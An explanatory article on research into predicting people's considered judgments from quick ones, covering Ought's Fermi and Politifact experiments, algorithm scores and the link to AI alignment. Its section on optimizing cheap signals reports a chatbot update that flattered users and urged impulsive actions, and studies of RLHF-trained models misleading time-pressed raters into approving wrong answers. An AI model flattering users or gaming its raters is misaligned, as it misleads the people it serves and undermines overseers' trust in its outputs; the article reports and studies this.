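# Predicting slow human judgments from fast ones with machine learning

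## Why predict slow judgments from fast ones

Predicting slow judgments means using machine learning to forecast what a person will conclude after careful thought or research, with training data that consist mostly of quick guesses. Evans's 2017 slides, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, use as their running example a claim Mitt Romney made in a 2012 interview, that as governor of Massachusetts he had not only slowed the growth of the state's government but cut it. A reader can search the web in a few minutes, but studying the state's accounts may take days. In the slides' illustrative figures, a reader named Alice puts the chance that the claim is true at 50% after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute, 20% after about five minutes, 25% after nine, and 0% once she has finished her research. A model that could predict her final judgment from her 20-second guess would save her days of work.

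In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) set out the problem, collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people and tried some standard algorithms on them. The seven authors worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and at Ought, a research non-profit that Andreas Stuhlmüller led. They concluded that their dataset was poorly suited to testing the algorithms, so their results are largely inconclusive. The problem still matters because anyone who trains an AI system on human ratings has to decide how long the raters should think.

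### Fast, slow and a few other terms

Evans and colleagues call a judgment fast if it takes roughly 30 seconds or less and comes easily to most people. A slow judgment may involve long reasoning, research, experiments or discussion with others, as when a doctor advises a patient after a thorough examination. The slow judgments in their own experiment, however, took a few minutes at most.

The terms "fast" and "slow" recall the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is quick and automatic, and System 2, which is effortful. Evans and colleagues acknowledge the similarity, but they classify judgments by how long they take and whether they use outside information, not by the underlying mental process. Someone who does arithmetic in ten seconds has made a fast judgment, even though the thinking was analytical. This definition is easy to apply because an experimenter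 can time an answer without a theory of how the person reached it. It also leaves open whether slower answers are better.

A label is a human answer attached to a training example, such as Alice's "20% likely to be true" for the Romney claim. A task is AI-complete if solving it fully would take general, human-level intelligence. Judging political claims plausibly qualifies, because they can concern anything from tax law to the climate. Calibration is how closely someone's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Of the claims to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% are true. Squared error is the square of the difference between a prediction and the actual value. If a person's final answer is 1.0, a prediction of 0.8 has a squared error of 0.04, and a prediction of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25.

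Calibration mattered to the project because its authors did not expect highly accurate predictions on AI-complete tasks. They wanted algorithms that would be confident where they had learned a pattern and uncertain elsewhere. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, Ought's web page for the project, explains that this matters for safety because a system should recognize when a situation is unfamiliar, then ask a person for guidance or fall back on an action known to be safe.

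In his slides, Evans gives two reasons for predicting Alice's opinion rather than the truth about Massachusetts. The judgments he ultimately cares about depend on preferences, which are neither true nor false. And even for political claims, the "correct" answers available are the verdicts of expert fact-checkers, some of which are wrong.

### The price of a careful label

Machine learning works best with many labels, but slow judgments are hard to collect in large numbers. Evans and colleagues imagine a student who wants recommendations for video lectures. If finding the errors in one lecture takes five hours of fact-checking, a million such evaluations would take five million hours, or a year of full-time work for about 2,500 people. In the same five hours, a person could make 600 judgments of 30 seconds each. Websites already hold vast numbers of fast judgments, such as clicks, likes and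 shares, which cost them almost nothing to collect.

Evans and colleagues gathered a small number of slow judgments and a much larger number of fast ones, and let the algorithm learn how the two relate. The fast judgments serve as noisy labels, which are often wrong but still informative. Developers could take a more direct route by trying to build algorithms that reason the way people do when they deliberate, or by finding a way to collect slow judgments on a huge scale. Paul Christiano, a researcher whose ideas influenced the whole project, had outlined a method for using increasingly expensive labels in 2016.

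The plan rests on Evans and colleagues' view that people often think like "anytime" algorithms. Computer scientists use this term for an algorithm that can be stopped at any point and still give a usable answer, which improves the longer it runs. If Alice is asked for a probability after 20 seconds, she will give one, and it will tend to be closer to her final view than a random number would be. Evans and colleagues mention long calculations as one exception, because a person may have no idea of the answer until the last step, in which case the early guesses are worthless.

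Early guesses are useful partly because they include a stated confidence. In Evans's illustrative table, Alice gives 0% after 20 seconds to the claim that Obama will enforce Sharia law, and still gives 0% after full research. She gives 50% to the claim that Marco Rubio skipped 18 defense votes, and ends at 100%. If a model learned that her quick 0% is reliable and her quick 50% is not, researchers could skip the expensive research on the Obama claim and spend the money on the Rubio claim. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest that a fixed budget may be better spent on a mixture of fast and slow judgments than on slow ones alone. They add that it remains to be seen how well mostly fast data would work for predicting slow judgments.

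### Approval after reflection

For Evans and Stuhlmüller, the lecture recommendations were partly a stand-in for alignment, the problem of keeping AI systems in line with what people want even when the systems become more capable than people.

Their argument starts from Christiano's design for an approval-directed agent, which picks the action that a particular person would rate highest if she considered it at length. A conventional reinforcement learner instead picks the actions it expects to bring the most reward. In Evans's slides, the person might spend five days weighing progress on the task against safety constraints and long-term effects. The design is attractive because nobody has to write down the right goal in advance.

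But an assistant may take thousands of actions in a day, and no one can deliberate for five days over each of them, so the system has to predict what the person would have said. *Implementing our considered judgment*, an Arbital essay by Christiano, describes a program that could ask for the person's help on only a random 1% of questions and predict the answers to the rest. The predictor has no advance information about which questions the person will see, so it cannot limit its accurate predictions to those.

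Evans and colleagues think imitating human decisions is promising only if the system imitates deliberate ones. A system that copied someone's snap reactions would quickly repeat the same mistakes. But one that made thousands of judgments per second like those people reach through deliberation could be far more capable than any person while remaining understandable to people.

An agent that perfectly predicts a person's approval is still limited by what that person can understand. If she cannot see why a chess move is good, she will not approve of it, and the agent will not play it. Christiano proposed amplification to raise this limit, and Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains it with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question and may delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of herself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but runs so fast that she gets its answer at once. About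 25 hours of thought can therefore go into an answer that takes her 15 minutes. If every copy has 100 copies of its own, the total passes 2,500 hours. In a real system, copies of an AI assistant would replace the copies of the person.

The amount of work grows about a hundredfold with each layer and soon becomes impractical. Distillation is meant to keep it manageable. Developers train a fast model to directly give the answers that the person and her assistants would reach together, then use that model as the assistant in the next round. Evans's slides cite a related example, the Go-playing program AlphaGo, in which a neural network learned to imitate the results of a slow search through possible moves.

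In the early rounds the assistants are weak and add little, so the amplified person is much like a person who has taken her time. Training a fast model to reproduce her answers is then close to predicting slow judgments, which is why Ought hoped to learn something about distillation from algorithms developed on its datasets. The resemblance weakens in later rounds, because the model has to reproduce answers that no unaided person could reach, and ordinary human deliberation provides no examples of those.

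Ought pursued the amplification half in a sister project on factored cognition, the idea of splitting a hard question into small pieces that people can answer without seeing the whole. It is an open question whether most hard thinking can be split this way. In an interview that Davey (2018) published as *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, Evans was unsure how widely this could work, because people often rely on intuition, which is much harder to break down than explicit reasoning. OpenAI's first experiments with amplification, in 2018, did not settle the question, because they used an algorithm in place of the human to keep the prototype simple.

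### What happens when a system optimizes for the cheap signal

In the 2017 slides, Evans considers using fast judgments instead of predicting slow ones. His "cheap signals" include quick human judgments, advertising revenue, stock prices and hand-written reward functions. They need no expensive data, work with standard methods and correlate with slow judgments. A system that optimizes for them might therefore at first act in ways people would approve of after careful thought. But he argues that the signals and slow judgments will ultimately diverge, and the system will be misaligned.

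The slides assert this in a line without deriving it, but the mechanism is not hard to fill in. Write the cheap score of an output as its worth on reflection plus an error:

R_cheap = R_considered + e

Among ordinary outputs, choosing high scorers mostly means choosing good ones. But the harder a system searches for high scores, the more of the outputs it finds will score high because e is large. On a lecture site, promoting whatever viewers like in the first 30 seconds would filter out inaudible and off-topic recordings, as a careful reviewer would want. After that, higher scores would come from qualities like confident delivery, which a lecture full of errors can also have. Davey recounts one user's experience on YouTube. After the scholar Zeynep Tufekci watched videos of Trump rallies for research, autoplay began to offer her white nationalist propaganda and Holocaust denial.

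The argument holds only if fast and slow judgments sometimes differ and the system can find the outputs on which they do. Extra thought would change few answers when people recognize objects in photographs, so predicting slow judgments would add little there. A website's owner could also reply that the site exists to entertain, and that fast judgments measure entertainment well. Evans and colleagues accept that this may be true, but point out that users sometimes want material, for study or a business decision, that they would still rate highly after checking it.

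Evans therefore set a demanding research goal. A system optimized for slow judgments should run about as fast as one optimized for easily collected signals such as clicks, need a training set of similar size, and not take 20 times as long to train. Otherwise developers would have a strong practical reason to keep using clicks.

OpenAI has since encountered a divergence much like the one he described. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that the company trains its models on a combination of reward signals, and that this update added one based on very fast judgments, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The clicks had seemed useful because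 a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update's changes, taken together, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The review before launch produced a similar conflict. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers, who spend a lot of time with each model, said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users, and later called that the wrong decision. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

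It is hard to say how much of this was due to speed. The update also changed the use of memory and fresher data, and OpenAI offered only an early assessment that the changes had caused the problem in combination. Its account includes no second, considered rating from the people who had clicked thumbs-up. Perhaps many of them would have given the same rating after more thought, since people can still enjoy flattery when they take their time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives some support to this idea. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard procedure in which a reward model learns to imitate human ratings and a language model then learns to score well with it. The paper's idealized analysis traces sycophancy to the preferences themselves, not to a failure to model them. If people's considered preferences share the bias, slower labels will not remove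 it.

*RLHS* (2025) comes closer to testing timing. It compares ordinary RLHF on immediate feedback with training on feedback given with simulated hindsight. Training on immediate feedback produced higher immediate satisfaction, while training on hindsight feedback produced higher later ratings and higher true utility for the user. However, hindsight supplies facts about consequences that more thinking at the time might not have produced. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) makes the related point that a single rating given during a conversation can mislead when the consequences of the advice arrive later.

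In an older experiment, Wen, Zhong and colleagues had people check a model's work under time limits, before and after RLHF (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). For questions about long passages, 35 raters had three minutes per answer. For programming problems, ten students had ten minutes per program. The correct answers to the reading questions came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, and a full set of automatic tests decided whether a program was correct. After training, the raters approved more of the model's work, although its correctness barely improved.

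| Task and reward used in training | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

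These numbers bear on Evans's argument less directly than they seem to. Three minutes is short for a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but it is not fast by the 2018 definition. Wen and colleagues also did not vary the time, so no group of raters had an hour with the same outputs. And the error rate rose most with the reward model built for the reading task, even though that model was trained on judgments from raters with no time limit.

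Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code for their 2026 critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, and found flaws in the training set-up. The training process had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the right answer in 86 to 88% of cases, and the reward models never saw the passages at all. This left the model little to learn except how to sound persuasive. Chandna and colleagues then reran the reading task with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of correctness. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two conditions, and said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the programming result.

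Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, the forum version of the critique, that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model because people short of time cannot check a long text. Treating little time as no access seems too strong, since a rater with three minutes can still search the passage for a quotation and find that it is missing.

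Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people, but they question how far the same happens with paid annotators in a standard pipeline. Studying the role of time calls for quick and considered judgments from the same person on the same question. Neither the GPT-4o episode nor Wen's experiment provides such pairs, but Evans and colleagues had built their data collection around them.

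## How the fast and slow judgments were collected

Many datasets record careful human judgments on hard questions. Evans and colleagues considered movie reviews, the scores that academics give each other's papers, court verdicts and the rulings of political fact-checkers. None of these included a quick answer from the same person to the same question, or recorded how much work went into the careful answer. For example, you can't tell from a peer reviewer's score whether they spent ten minutes or two hours on the paper. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues had timed people's judgments of images altered to fool both humans and computers, but recognizing images is not AI-complete, and even the slower judgments were quick.

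The team had to collect its own data. It wanted AI-complete tasks on which thinking or research improves people's answers. Quick answers had to help predict slow ones without fully determining them. People also had to differ in knowledge and questions had to differ in difficulty, because otherwise an algorithm would gain nothing from knowing who was answering or what the question was. The team also looked for questions with known correct answers, which are not needed for predicting slow judgments but make some extra experiments possible.

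### Fermi comparisons and Politifact statements

Fermi estimation means working out a rough answer from a few facts and some arithmetic. In the Fermi task, users judged whether one quantity was smaller than another. One question was whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, is less than 15 million. A user can answer this by estimating each part. Moscow has more than ten million inhabitants and the hands are far more than two degrees apart, so the product is well above 15 million and the statement is false. The rules forbade looking anything up, since a search would have made the questions trivial.

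In the Politifact task, users judged whether claims by American politicians and journalists were true. One was Republican Rob Portman's claim that Ohio had lost over 100,000 more jobs since the stimulus package passed. For this task, users could search the web. The claims came from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, whose verdicts served as the correct answers. A PolitiFact writer researches each claim and recommends a ruling, and a panel of at least three editors decides.

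In both tasks, users gave a probability that the statement was true and aimed to keep their mean squared error low. Always answering 50% gives a mean squared error of 0.25, while a single confident wrong answer can have a squared error as high as 1.

### The pilot with paid workers

The team first tried the tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online jobs for pay. Evans's 2017 slides reproduce part of a draft paper that describes this pilot. The pilot used 500 questions per task, half of them true, and 250 recruits per task, who had all passed a standard reasoning test. Recruits answered each question four times in a row. On Fermi, answers were due after 5, 20, 80 and 320 seconds in total, and on Politifact after 20, 60, 180 and 540 seconds. Recruits earned a base payment plus a bonus that depended on their squared error. The draft reports 37,562 responses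 in the full dataset. A separate slide on the Politifact data lists about 150 judges and 20,000 judgments, and Evans does not explain why this differs from the draft's 250 recruits.

Accuracy rose from 59% for the quickest answers to 79% for the slowest on Fermi, and from 56% to 65% on Politifact. Always giving the more common answer would have been right 51% of the time on Fermi and 52% on Politifact, so the quickest answers contained a little information. These averages may overstate how accurate the typical recruit was, because people answered questions in batches of ten and could continue only if at least 70% of their answers so far were correct, so the better participants supplied more of the data.

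Few people switched sides. The draft counts a change of mind when someone moves from below 50% to above it, or the reverse, between one answer and the next. On Politifact, this happened 12% of the time at the second answer, 11% at the third and 5% at the last. On Fermi, the rates were 13%, 13% and 6%. These figures exclude moves away from exactly 50%, which were common. On Fermi, participants mostly answered 50% at first and 0% or 100% by the end.

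This growing confidence explains an odd result in the pilot. On Politifact, squared error tended to rise with more time, even though accuracy rose too. Suppose a participant states the same confidence c in every answer, and a share r of her answers are right. Her mean squared error is

r(1 − c)² + (1 − r)c² = (c − r)² + r(1 − r)

The term r(1 − r) shrinks as she becomes more accurate, but (c − r)² grows with the gap between her confidence c and her accuracy r. If her accuracy rose from 56% to 65%, as it did for Politifact in the pilot, and her confidence rose from 55% to 90%, her error would still rise from about 0.25 to 0.29. If her confidence rose only to 75%, her error would fall to 0.24.

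On Fermi, squared error tended to fall with more time, but only among the more accurate participants. On Politifact, Evans found that even the best fifth of participants stopped improving after about 200 seconds. Participants also left much of their time unused, particularly in the longer periods.

### The main experiment with volunteers

For the main experiment, Evans and colleagues replaced paid workers with volunteers. They had found it hard to design a payment scheme that would get workers to make an honest effort, rather than answer 50% every time, and keep them from cheating on the Fermi questions. A bonus for accuracy would reward a forbidden web search as much as careful thought.

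The volunteers were recruited through social media and wanted to improve their probabilistic judgments. Ought built them a web app, ThinkAgain, which gave them feedback on their accuracy and calibration instead of money. In its call for volunteers, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) described the tasks as games that anyone could play without signing up.

Volunteers answered each question three times. On Fermi, they had 15 seconds for the fast judgment, then another 60 seconds to change it, then another 180. The last answer counted as the slow judgment. Users did not have to use all the time, so a "slow" judgment on a very easy or very hard question may have taken 30 seconds or less. In the pilot, the team had treated the correct answer as the most thorough judgment, but now it wanted to predict each user's final answer, whether or not it was correct.

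| | Fermi | Politifact |
|---|---|---|
| Successive periods | 15, 60 and 180 seconds | 30, 90 and 360 seconds |
| Judgments | 18,577 | 7,974 |
| Users | 619 | 594 |
| Questions or statements | 2,379 | 1,769 |

In a third game, machine learning researchers judged how useful papers in their field were for their own research, in return for recommendations of papers they might like. These judgments had no correct answer and were closer to the judgments of preference that had motivated the project, but too few volunteers took part and the team dropped the task from its analysis.

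### Fast and slow answers were too alike

The volunteers' slow judgments were more accurate than their fast ones on average, but the difference was smaller than Evans and colleagues had hoped. Volunteers often started at 50% and grew more confident either way, while those who were confident from the start were less likely to change their answer. This makes the test weak, because when the fast and slow answers are nearly the same, a model can do well by copying the fast one without learning what deliberation changes.

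One likely reason is that the slow judgments took minutes, while the project was motivated by judgments that take hours. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *How does PolitiFact Georgia’s Truth-O-Meter work?*, the research behind a single fact-check can take hours, days or longer. The volunteers had at most eight minutes for a Politifact statement and just over four for a Fermi question, so their judgments could not show how people's views change over an afternoon of research.

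A longer time limit alone would probably not have fixed this, since the paid workers had not used the time they already had. Evans and colleagues recommend a task that requires more thinking and research, where each bit of extra work slightly improves the answer. If more work is unlikely to help, people will avoid it unless the pay is very good.

The procedure may also have made the fast and slow answers more alike. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) had people judge whether news headlines were accurate, first within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, then again with no time limit. People believed fewer of the false headlines on the second try. A comparison group answered only once, with no time limit. This group told true from false better than people who had first given a quick answer, both on politically neutral headlines and on those that clashed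 with the reader's politics. The early guess seems to have partly anchored the later one, although Bago and colleagues found no such effect for headlines that suited the reader's politics. ThinkAgain's users also committed to an answer before deliberating, but without a group that answered only at the end, there is no way to tell how much this affected their later answers.

*QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) produced a much larger gap between fast and slow answers, using the long reading passages that Wen's team later used in its experiment. Some annotators saw the passage for only 40 seconds and then had five seconds to choose an answer, while others read it in full without a time limit. On about half of the 6,737 questions, most of the hurried annotators were wrong. Careful readers reached 89.1% accuracy on these questions by majority vote. The gap was partly by design, because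 question writers earned a bonus for questions that only careful readers could answer. Each question cost $9.10. The fast and slow answers came from different groups of people, so the dataset cannot be used to study how one person's view develops.

Nighojkar, Moydinboyev and colleagues (2025), in *Giving AI Personalities Leads to More Human-Like Reasoning*, collected fast and slow judgments from the same people. Participants read a premise, solved a riddle as a distraction, then quickly judged whether a conclusion followed. Later they had two minutes to judge the same conclusion with the premise in view, and wrote down their reasoning. The quick answers correlated with the slow ones more strongly than any other feature the researchers checked, such as the length of the text. But the correlation was between average answers to each item, so it doesn't show how well a person's quick answer predicts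 that same person's slow one. The researchers left that prediction to future work, and their dataset of 45 items would be small for it.

### Skill was hard to tell from luck

Evans and colleagues expected some users to be better than others overall, and some to be stronger on, for example, science than on sports. Participants' scores varied widely in the pilot, and in the draft paper they attributed this to differences in skill. Luck also produces a wide spread. If everyone had a 70% chance of being right on each of ten questions, about 15% would still get nine or ten right, and another 15% would get five or fewer.

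To separate skill from luck, the team ran a split-half test on the Fermi data. They randomly divided the judgments into two halves, grouped users from best to worst by their squared error on one half, and compared the same groups on the other. Users who had only been lucky should fall back toward the average on the second half, while skilled users should stay ahead. The team excluded users with fewer than six judgments and repeated the split five times. The results were consistent with the best two-thirds of users being equally skilled.

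That does not prove they were equally good, because the median user answered only five questions in each task, and small samples can hide real differences. People who volunteer to practice their probabilistic judgment may also be more alike than the general public. Either way, the data were of little use for collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's answers from those of similar people. Evans and colleagues suggest collecting much more data per user and reducing the noise with practice questions, clearer wording and more engaging tasks.

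### Answers carried little information

Users picked one of 20 probabilities for a statement that was either true or false. They answered many easy questions with 95 to 100% confidence and many hard ones with 50 to 55%. Few were systematically wrong, so slow judgments of true statements generally fell between 60% and 100%.

That range is narrow in terms of squared error. A model that knew a statement was true and always predicted a slow judgment of 80% would never have a squared error above 0.04 within it. A model that understands a particular user therefore has little room to beat one that does not. Evans and colleagues propose richer answers, such as numerical ratings, choices among many categories or written reviews, though these would be harder to predict. They also suggest questions without a correct answer, as in the abandoned task on machine learning papers. Someone reviewing a nonfiction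 book, for example, considers both whether its facts are right and whether they learned anything from it.

### There were too few questions to learn from their text

Mean squared error differed clearly between questions, but not between users. On many questions it was near zero because most users were confidently right. On others it was near 0.25, and on some counterintuitive questions it was higher, so users would have done better to answer 50%.

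The algorithms could hardly exploit this, because recognizing from the wording that a question will be hard takes knowledge of language and of the world, and each task had fewer than 2,500 questions to learn it from. A model that cannot use the text has to rely on other people's answers, so it is useless for a question nobody has answered yet. Evans and colleagues thought millions of questions might be enough, with mostly fast judgments to limit the cost. The alternative was a task for which pre-trained language models were already useful, such as judging the sentiment of a text. Ought published a script that generates more Fermi questions, but these come without human answers.

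Ought reported in a 2018 progress update that two team members had also tried to predict users' slow judgments by hand from the training data. They found it very difficult and did about as well as simple predictive models. This is some evidence that the algorithms were not missing patterns that a person would easily notice. Ought called the scientific gain small for the labor involved, which included about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time. It still considered the problem important, but decided to wait for data from its factored cognition project, because lessons from Fermi and Politifact questions might not apply to the setting it cared about most.

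## How well algorithms predicted the slow judgments

Evans and colleagues write h(q, u, t) for the probability that user u gives to question q at time t, where t is 0 for the fast judgment, 1 for the middle one and 2 for the slow one. If Alice gives a statement 50% at first, 40% a minute later and 10% at the end, her h(q, u, 2) is 0.1. The algorithm's prediction is written ĥ, and its score is the mean squared error over T, the question-user pairs that the team kept for the test:

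(1/|T|) Σ [h(q, u, 2) − ĥ(q, u, 2)]²

The training data contain judgments from all three times, but only the slow ones count in the test. The score doesn't depend on whether the statement is true. For example, if Alice's slow judgment of a true statement is 10%, the perfect prediction is 0.1.

The formula also ignores the algorithm's uncertainty. A prediction of 0.5 may mean that Alice will probably answer 50%, or that she is equally likely to answer 0% or 100%. Both get the same score, although the project aimed for algorithms that can distinguish the two cases.

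### Hiding most of the slow judgments

The volunteers gave a slow judgment wherever they gave a fast one, so the team imitated a dataset with few slow judgments by masking (hiding) most of them from the algorithms during training. "Light" masking hid the slow and middle judgments for 60% of question-user pairs and only the slow one for another 30%, leaving a slow judgment for about 10% of pairs. Under "heavy" masking the shares were 90% and 7%, which left about 3%, or roughly 200 slow judgments on Fermi and 100 on Politifact.

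The team also kept the answers to the test from leaking into the training data. For every slow judgment in the test, it removed the same person's middle judgment on that question, and 80% of the time it removed the fast one too. An algorithm therefore usually had to predict a person's final answer without data on their first guess.

That matters because Evans planned two uses for easily collected signals in his 2017 slides. During training, they would make up for the shortage of slow labels. At prediction time, Alice's own quick guess would make an AI-complete question easier, since it reflects knowledge the algorithm lacks. The main experiment mostly tested the first use.

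### The algorithms

K-nearest neighbors, a standard form of collaborative filtering, predicts Alice's answer to a question by averaging the answers of people who answered past questions much as she did. The method does not account for time, so the team treated each combination of user and time as a separate user, such as Alice after 15 seconds and Alice after four minutes. The algorithm could detect that these two users tended to agree, but not that the second was the same person with more time to think.

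Singular value decomposition (SVD) used the same rearranged data, which can be seen as a table with a row for each of these separate users, a column for each question, and most cells empty. SVD gives every row and column a short list of numbers, chosen so that combining a row's list with a column's list comes close to the known answer in that cell. It then combines the lists the same way to fill the empty cells. With movies, one number in a film's list might capture how funny it is, and the matching number in a viewer's list how much they like comedy.

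Neural collaborative filtering also learns a list of numbers for each user and each question, but it uses a neural network to turn them into a sequence of three judgments, preserving their order in time. A linear version required the three judgments to lie on a straight line.

The hierarchical Bayesian regression pools everyone's judgments on a question, regardless of who made them, and fits a line through them over time. If people average 50% at first and 60% at the middle stage, the line predicts 70% for the slow judgment. When a question has few answers, the model relies on the pattern across other questions. This happened often, because the average Fermi question was answered by only about three people and the average Politifact statement by about two.

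None of these methods made effective use of the question's wording. Evans and colleagues tried several language models but found it hard to train them on so little data without overfitting (learning the quirks of the training examples instead of general patterns). They did not publish the results.

For comparison, the team added two "clairvoyant" models that had access to the correct answers. Clairvoyant predicts that every user will give the correct answer with full confidence. Clairvoyant Mean predicts the probability that users typically give to true statements or to false ones, depending on which the statement is.

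### The scores

The table gives the mean squared error with all slow judgments available and under heavy masking.

| | Fermi, unmasked | Fermi, heavy | Politifact, unmasked | Politifact, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | 0.115 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.133 |
| SVD | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Neural | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Linear neural | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 |
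| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Clairvoyant | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Clairvoyant Mean | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

With all the slow judgments, the lowest squared error was 29% below that of always guessing 50% on Fermi and 10% below it on Politifact. Under heavy masking, these improvements shrank to 19% and 7%. In percentage points, after taking square roots, guessing 50% on Fermi was off by about 37 and the regression with all the slow judgments by about 31. On Politifact under heavy masking, the best methods were off by about 36 points, one point better than guessing 50%.

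Evans and colleagues expected the neural methods to do well because they model users, questions and time together. But on Fermi they barely matched the 50% guess, and under heavy masking the linear version did worse. The team attributes this partly to the difficulty of distinguishing differences between users from noise. The linear neural method also assumes, like the regression, that judgments change linearly over time, but it had to learn which answers to fit the line to, and it did not.

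Small differences between the scores mean little. SVD's error on Fermi was 0.113 under light masking and 0.112 under heavy masking, even though heavy masking left it with less data. Evans and colleagues' table gives no margins of error, so the small gap between SVD and the regression is best treated as a tie.

### Why knowing the truth was not enough

Clairvoyant did worst of all, and an example helps to explain why. Suppose a statement is true and four people end at 95%, 95%, 50% and 10%. Clairvoyant predicts 100% for each, so its squared errors are 0.0025, 0.0025, 0.25 and 0.81, an average of about 0.27. Predicting 50% for each gives squared errors of 0.2025, 0.2025, 0 and 0.16, an average of about 0.14. Predicting 100% is more accurate than predicting 50% only for people who end above 75%, and its error is very large when someone is confidently wrong.

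Clairvoyant Mean would do better in this example by predicting the four people's average, 62.5%, for an error of about 0.13. It scored 0.111 and 0.112 on the actual data. Comparing those scores with the scores for guessing 50% suggests that volunteers gave the correct side an average probability of roughly two-thirds.

The prediction in the Clairvoyant row is always the correct answer, so its error is the volunteers' own mean squared error in the test. For slow judgments on Politifact, this was 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. This seems inconsistent with Evans and colleagues' remark that slow judgments of true statements generally fell between 60% and 100%. No answer in that range has a squared error above 0.16, so many individual answers must have been further from the truth.

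Evans and colleagues concluded from Clairvoyant Mean that a strong language and reasoning model could improve the predictions by working out the correct answers. The Politifact scores support this, though the gain would be modest, with the error under heavy masking falling from 0.127 to 0.112. On Fermi, the regression had a lower error than Clairvoyant Mean when it had all the slow judgments (0.098 against 0.111), so other people's judgments of a question predicted a user's answer better than the truth did. A model with both kinds of information might do better than either, but the team did not report one.

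### How much the fast judgments helped

With about 97% of the slow judgments masked, the best methods kept about two-thirds of their advantage over guessing on both tasks. On its own, this result might suggest that fast judgments can replace most slow ones.

Every condition included fast judgments, so the results don't show how much those judgments contributed. To measure that, the team would have had to train the same algorithms on only the remaining 3% of slow judgments, then again with the fast ones added. The fast and slow answers were also very similar, so hiding a slow judgment often removed little information. The same masking could reduce accuracy far more on a task where research regularly overturns people's first impressions.

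The team also drew the test set at random from the whole dataset, so the same users and questions could appear in both training and test. The regression could predict Alice's answer to the Moscow question from Bob's answer to it. Without such answers it could only use the average pattern, so its success is weak evidence about whether an algorithm can learn how deliberation works.

The 2017 pilot came closer to measuring the value of different labels. Evans and his collaborators fixed the total cost of the human work and compared two mixtures of judgments. The first had about ten quick judgments for every slower one, and the second had about two. He concluded that giving people time for research or calculation helps the models, which favors the second mixture. The draft paper in his slides also claims that quick judgments are useful for predicting considered ones. However, the pilot's models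 predicted the correct answer, not the person's own final view.

### The check by hand and the end of the project

Ryan Carey and Tom McGrath, who co-wrote the 2018 paper, tried to predict the slow judgments by hand to learn how close the algorithms were to human level. They only matched simple models, but two people's scores are weak evidence of the best possible score. They may also have lacked knowledge that a much larger model could have, such as a broad sense of which facts most people know.

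Carey then surveyed the team about what had gone wrong. In its next academic collaboration, Ought planned to discuss the goals and the bigger picture in more depth when people joined, and to decide every month whether to continue, change course or cancel. It put further work on the prediction problem on hold, and its project page lists the ThinkAgain app as discontinued.

### Language models on political claims

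In 2018, a model that could accurately judge political statements seemed a long way off. Several groups have since tested language models on PolitiFact's archive. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these tests, which used 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 and more than 6,000 claims. The models had to choose among PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The researchers scored each model by macro F1, which is the average of its F1 scores on the six ratings. The F1 score for a rating combines how often the model is right when it gives that rating with the share of claims with that rating that it finds. A perfect score is 1.

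Standard models working from memory scored only about 0.1 to 0.3, and models trained to reason at length scored 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's models. When DeVerna and colleagues gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score was 0.90.

The high scores are weaker evidence of judgment than they seem. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the six retrieved for 98% of claims, so the models mostly had to find the verdict and copy it. With search alone, GPT-4o linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers. Looking up verdicts would still be useful for Evans's purpose, because a predictor of Alice's final view can use the correct answer from any source, but it would not help with a claim that no fact-checker has examined.

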